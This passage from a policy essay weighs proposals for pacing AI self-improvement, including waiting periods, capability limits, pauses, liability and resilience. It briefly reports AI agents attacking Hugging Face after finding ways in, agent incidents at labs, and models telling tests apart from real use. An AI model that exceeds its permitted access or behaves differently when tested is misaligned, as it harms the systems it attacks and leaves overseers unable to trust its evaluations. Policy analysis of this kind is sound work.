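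**Present harms lose attention.** Money and staff that go to a future risk can't also go to fraud, biased software or lost jobs. The cost rule can account for this by counting what the money would otherwise have achieved. Suppose each unit spent on present harms would prevent a loss of 3. The cheap plan in the invented example then costs 3, so it needs a 3 percent chance instead of 1 percent. The expensive plan costs 150, more than the 100 it could save, so no forecast would justify it.

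The objection is therefore strong only against expensive plans. It is also weaker when the same work serves present needs as well as future ones, as when a testing body looks for dangerous behaviour in models already in use. But some plans, such as rules for mining asteroids, help no one today, and their supporters should admit that these plans compete with work that does.

**Early rules may be wrong and hard to undo.** According to Sarma and colleagues, premature regulation can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source developers and prevent people from using AI for defence. Much of this harm is invisible because nobody can count the research that people never tried.

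The EU has already revised its AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announcement presents the June changes as a way to help companies comply while keeping the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic. In her view, the law's requirements for high-risk systems are still excessive, and the EU has only postponed them. If she is right, a parliament can postpone a bad rule much more easily than it can repair one. But the postponement came before the rules applied, so there is still time to fix them.

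Lawmakers can also decide in advance how a rule will end. START I was to last 15 years unless the parties extended it, and either country could leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests. An AI law could similarly expire unless a parliament renewed it. But a company may put off an expensive change if it expects the law to lapse, and a treaty is less reassuring if a partner can leave in six months.

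**Later planners will know more.** Economists have a well-developed version of this objection, which holds that being able to wait has a value of its own when a decision is hard to reverse and its results are uncertain. *Metis AI* (2026) traces one form of the idea to a 1974 paper on the environment by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher. The same reasoning can also support acting early, since failing to prepare may be just as irreversible as preparing badly. In discussing climate policy, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) finds that waiting can be best if people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better if they learn slowly and the climate could tip quickly.

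An explosion like the one Li and colleagues model looks more like the second case, because the decisive evidence may arrive only months before the event. People still have options between full commitment and doing nothing. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) makes this point about companies deciding when to adopt AI. Waiting keeps a company's options open but teaches it nothing about using the technology. A small pilot is worth paying for if it gives the company better options when it makes the larger decision.

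In the invented example, suppose that it will be clear in a year whether the event is coming. If people start the expensive plan only then, it has an even chance of being ready in time. It would save 50 on average and cost 50, so waiting would have no net benefit. Now suppose that spending 2 on groundwork today would guarantee that the plan is ready in time even if people start it next year. They could then wait and pay the 50 only if they knew the event was coming.

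| Chance of the event | Start the full plan now | Wait a year | Do groundwork, decide in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +30 | 0 | +38 |
| 40% | −10 | 0 | +18 |
| 8% | −42 | 0 | +2 |

The three people who disagreed about the expensive plan now all prefer to start with the groundwork. Even the one who expects the event around 2070 gains a little from it, and the one who expects the event in 2030 does better than by committing everything today. But this result depends on the clear sign arriving within the year. If the sign came too late for even a well-prepared plan, the groundwork would be wasted, and the person who expects the event in 2030 would have done better to start the full plan at once.

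## What the proposed plans assume about timing

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked for groundwork of this kind in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which urged the US government to back international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and some smaller laboratories. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter.

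The signatories gave no date and didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that they wanted the tools ready in case a slowdown ever becomes necessary. OpenAI supported them, also without giving a date. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* quotes the company as saying that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

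The letter's request suits almost any timeline, provided people can build the tools before an explosion begins. The tools would presumably include ways to check that a rival is slowing down too, since Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes laboratories that can't safely slow down alone. If no explosion comes, people will have spent some effort on research and diplomacy. The letter's weakness is that it doesn't say when to use the tools, which help only if someone has agreed on that.

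### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he had concluded that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that companies must slow it down so safety work could keep up.

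Amodei's outline for a US law, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), followed on November 30. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing, and let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block a release or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. He rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

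One part of the outline directly addresses an intelligence explosion. Amodei wants to prevent "full RSI", or recursive self-improvement without any human intervention or understanding. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may soon be able to. His proposed rule would make a company that had trained a much more capable model wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. An agency could lengthen the wait.

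The wait sets a minimum length for each round of improvement, and Ord's argument about generation time implies that such a minimum rules out growth to infinity. The table shows how long a round would take if work on the next model could start only after the wait.

| Round without a wait | With 14 days | With 60 days | With 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 194 days | 240 days | 270 days |
| 90 days | 104 days | 150 days | 180 days |
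| 30 days | 44 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| 10 days | 24 days | 70 days | 100 days |

A 90-day wait makes a six-month round 50% longer, but it makes a ten-day round ten times as long. The rule therefore does fairly little harm if the alarm is false. During the wait, a company could still sell the new model and use the old one for research, so it would lose only the new model's advantage at research. That advantage is large only if AI is greatly speeding up AI research, which is when the rule is needed.

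The real effect would be smaller than in the table, because the old model keeps working. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. So each milestone moves by roughly one or two waiting periods, which isn't long enough to pass a law or negotiate a treaty.

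Two weeks might be long enough to find a problem, since the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI noticed what their agents were doing in July 2026 within that time. But Anthropic's earliest incident went unnoticed for months longer than even 90 days.

A company could also evade the rule by presenting a large advance as a series of small ones, none of them "significantly" better than the last. Someone would also have to decide which uses of a model count as improving its successor. Amodei points out that companies have used AI for years on mundane jobs such as writing code to filter training data. An outsider couldn't enforce that distinction, so the wait depends on having evaluators inside the company.

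Anthropic has adopted a weaker version on its own, as an experiment. It will wait 14 days, which BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors and rivals. It also postponed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling this delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Anthropic can still use the six weeks to protect the model's weights from theft.

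### Critics who want more

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project support most of the outline but think it doesn't go nearly far enough. They think making superintelligence safe will take many years, and the United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so the two countries will probably have to slow down together. They would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. If that failed and China seemed determined to race, they would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race.

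This plan assumes a very near date. The same group expects AI to take over AI research in 2027, and if they are right, a 90-day wait is a minor adjustment. If the takeover is ten years away, a pause now would delay new medicines and much else for little benefit, and might let a rival catch up. The plan also depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe, which nobody can estimate well. Amodei says the right choices can make the risks "very small", but Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

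The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is harsher. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing down to 50. After reading the new outline, he revised the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the dangerous level, in which case the six 14-day waits would add up to 12 weeks.

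The driver in Häggström's fog should stop, because stopping loses only time. A country that stops alone may also lose its lead. If the best Chinese models are only about four months behind, the proposed waits of three and a half to five months, observed only in the United States, could erase that lead. That is a strong reason to want China to wait as well. Washington and Beijing have so far agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a start but doesn't slow AI development in either country.

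### Altman's limit on superintelligence

On the day Amodei's outline came out, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. Google DeepMind also asked for limits that day, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues for building smarter AI and limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds.

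On the podcast released on December 6, Altman extended this to recursive self-improvement. He wants laboratories to agree on "common limits" on how fast and how far it may go, as quoted in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026). He described himself as a natural accelerationist who had reached this conclusion with regret. He also thought such limits mattered more than a rule letting the public use new models before companies use them for automated research. That rule would work much like Amodei's wait. Sanders reports that the limits needn't last forever because Altman expects people to get smarter too.

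Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity", but his plan to limit AI capability doesn't depend on the singularity being near. The limit takes effect when AI reaches it, whether in 2027 or 2060, and does almost no harm if AI stalls first. This is an advantage over any plan tied to fixed dates.

The limit is hard to state. OpenAI refers to perplexity, which normally describes how well a language model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10, and a lower figure is better. Perplexity is precise and easy to calculate, but it is weak direct evidence of whether a model can deceive its overseers or design its successor. Training that makes a model more useful can also worsen its perplexity on ordinary text. Riemer and Peter's objection that human and machine intelligence don't share a single scale also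 applies to any limit "relative to people".

In *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That would be fair if each company could decide that its own safeguards were good enough to raise the limit, but a limit that rises in steps could still be strict if an outside body decided when to raise it.

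### Sacks and the leaked bill

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it should restrain (AIAIAI.FYI, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits*, 2026). Sacks had made similar accusations in September. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" the Anthropic researcher's resignation that set off the new push for reform.

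Anthropic's motives don't settle whether its plan would work, but the plan's parts would burden different companies. Audits and risk assessments have fixed costs that a giant company can absorb more easily than a small rival, so Sacks has a point about those, unless the law exempts small developers. The waiting period, however, applies to whoever has just built a much better model, and Anthropic has lately been in or near the lead. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose a rule that stops it from using its best model for three months.

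The charge of capture fits Anthropic's earlier draft better. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. As The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It did not require evaluators to be licensed, and it let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. That would be very hard to show for a danger that may become clear only months ahead. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and would change.

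Amodei's November outline is stronger on all three points. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would do the testing. Officials could use an administrative process to block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, without proving that disaster was imminent. Federal law would mostly set a minimum that states could exceed. But an outline in an essay isn't binding, and the text of a revised bill will be much better evidence of what Anthropic wants.

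Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks would rather have the courts discipline AI companies through product liability than set up a system of official approval. Constantin also reports that strict liability rules take effect in Europe on December 9, 2026. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm caused by a defective product even if it took reasonable care.

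Holding companies liable for harm doesn't require a forecast, and it costs little if nothing goes wrong. It works well for harms that a company can afford to pay for. But a company worth $1 trillion can't lose more than $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit is no stronger for a $100 trillion catastrophe than for a $1 trillion one. If people permanently lost control of AI, there might be no courts to hear a case. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and Mowshowitz agrees with him.

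### What could trigger a plan

Most of these plans need a signal for when to act. Lawmakers have usually chosen the amount of computing used to train a model, because a company can count it before the model exists. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

A threshold based on training compute can miss models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, reported that the company used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically overestimated how much compute these models took to train.

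A fixed threshold will also let through increasingly capable models. If better software keeps halving the computing needed for a given ability every 4.5 months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.6 × 10^25 in a year and 2.5 × 10^24 in two years. Lawmakers could keep lowering the threshold, but it would then catch many harmless models too.

Computing power still matters, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. That supports a different rule, preferred by Lifland and his colleagues, which would cap the total computing a company uses for AI research, including experiments and AI workers. In the simple model of a software explosion, permanently halving the AI workforce postpones the point where the model reaches infinity by more than two years, so a cap could delay an explosion by years rather than the months gained from a wait. But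 a strict cap slows research from the first day, so a false alarm would sacrifice a lot of research.

A trigger could also depend on what models can do. Amodei's wait and Altman's thresholds both need a measure of capability. Tests measure what people worry about, but they lag behind events, and models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use.

The laboratories' own safety policies mostly use the share of research that AI can do, or how much it speeds research up:

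- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, sets a "high" threshold at a model that helps each researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. The "critical" threshold is fully automated research. Either a superhuman research agent would meet it, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as of September 2025, has one threshold for AI that has substantially accelerated progress compared with historical rates. Another is for AI that can fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost.
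- Anthropic's policy, in its 2025 version, put the lower threshold at AI that can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The higher one was a dramatic acceleration of AI progress.

Anthropic's models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold and may soon meet the one for dramatic acceleration. The most relevant trigger in any of these policies may therefore take effect before Congress has voted on anything.

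Some of the thresholds would give warning very late. In the simple model, progress reaches five times its starting pace 3.3 months before the formula reaches infinity. A company that waited for that pace to last "several months" would confirm the explosion at about that point. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research agent, should give earlier warning, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had built one.

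Generation time, the length of a round, is easier to check because a company's records show when it finished training one model and when it began using that model to build the next. If the rounds kept getting shorter, the agency in Amodei's outline could lengthen the wait. Splitting one large advance into many small ones would make this measure misleading too, so it would work best alongside a test of capability.

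### Institutions and resilience

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on people and organisations than on its capabilities. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on work that is easy to verify and on open-ended work. They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defence.

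Resilience means being able to absorb harm and recover from it. People need it against criminals and accidents as well as superintelligence, so little of the money spent on it would be wasted if the alarm about superintelligence proved false. It also makes some kinds of loss of control less likely. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face only because they found ways in, and better-defended computers would have had fewer.

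In a fast scenario, only defences already in place help, such as patched software, offline backups and staff who can run a power grid by hand. Retraining workers or reforming universities would come far too late if AI took over AI research in 2027. Institutional reform can help in a short time if it speeds up other measures, for example by letting an agency hire specialists quickly or issue temporary rules in an emergency.

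Some resilience measures take longer to put in place than a treaty. On December 5, Sanders reports, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had separately found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, though US agencies see no immediate and widespread threat. Replacing cryptography takes years. In 2016, the US standards agency NIST began looking for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It published the first standards in 2024 and aims to finish the switch by 2035. So even people who doubt that a singularity is coming have reason to start some of this work early.

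Resilience would help people survive what AI laboratories produce, but it wouldn't slow the feedback loop inside them. It therefore complements a speed limit but can't replace one.

### The plans side by side

The lead times below are rough estimates, based on how long similar laws, agencies and treaties have taken.

| Plan | Timing it assumes | Lead time | Cost if the alarm is false | Reversible? |
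|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' pacing tools | None | One to four years | Low | Yes |
| Testing and evaluators inside companies | Dangerous models soon | Months if voluntary, a year or more by law | Low to moderate, with some benefit anyway | Yes |
| Power to block models | Dangerous models soon | A year or more | Moderate, if officials block safe models | A single block is easy to lift, the power itself less so |
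| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Full self-improvement in the near future | Immediate if voluntary, a year or more by law | Low | Yes |
| Altman's capability limits | None | Unknown, since it needs a measure and a deal between laboratories | Very low if AI never reaches them | Yes, by design |
| Pause, then a treaty | Automated AI research in 2027 | Months for a pause, two to twelve years for a treaty | High | The pause is, but a lost lead may not be |
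| Liability | None, but harms must be small enough to pay for | Already partly in force | Low | Yes |
| Resilience | None | Days for a patch, well over a decade for new cryptography | Very low | Rarely necessary |

Almost everyone has reason to support the plans that require little sacrifice, including people who expect no singularity for decades. The pause requires much more, so it makes sense only to someone who thinks the danger is both close and hard to fix. All of these plans at least target people who can change the outcome, unlike Mo Gawdat's hope that the public will raise AI well.

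Lead times are the bigger problem. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (September 2026) reported that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, a federal law passed at normal speed would probably come afterwards, so the only measures working in time would be those that companies adopt voluntarily or that governments can order under existing powers. The only speed limit any company has adopted is Anthropic's 14 days.
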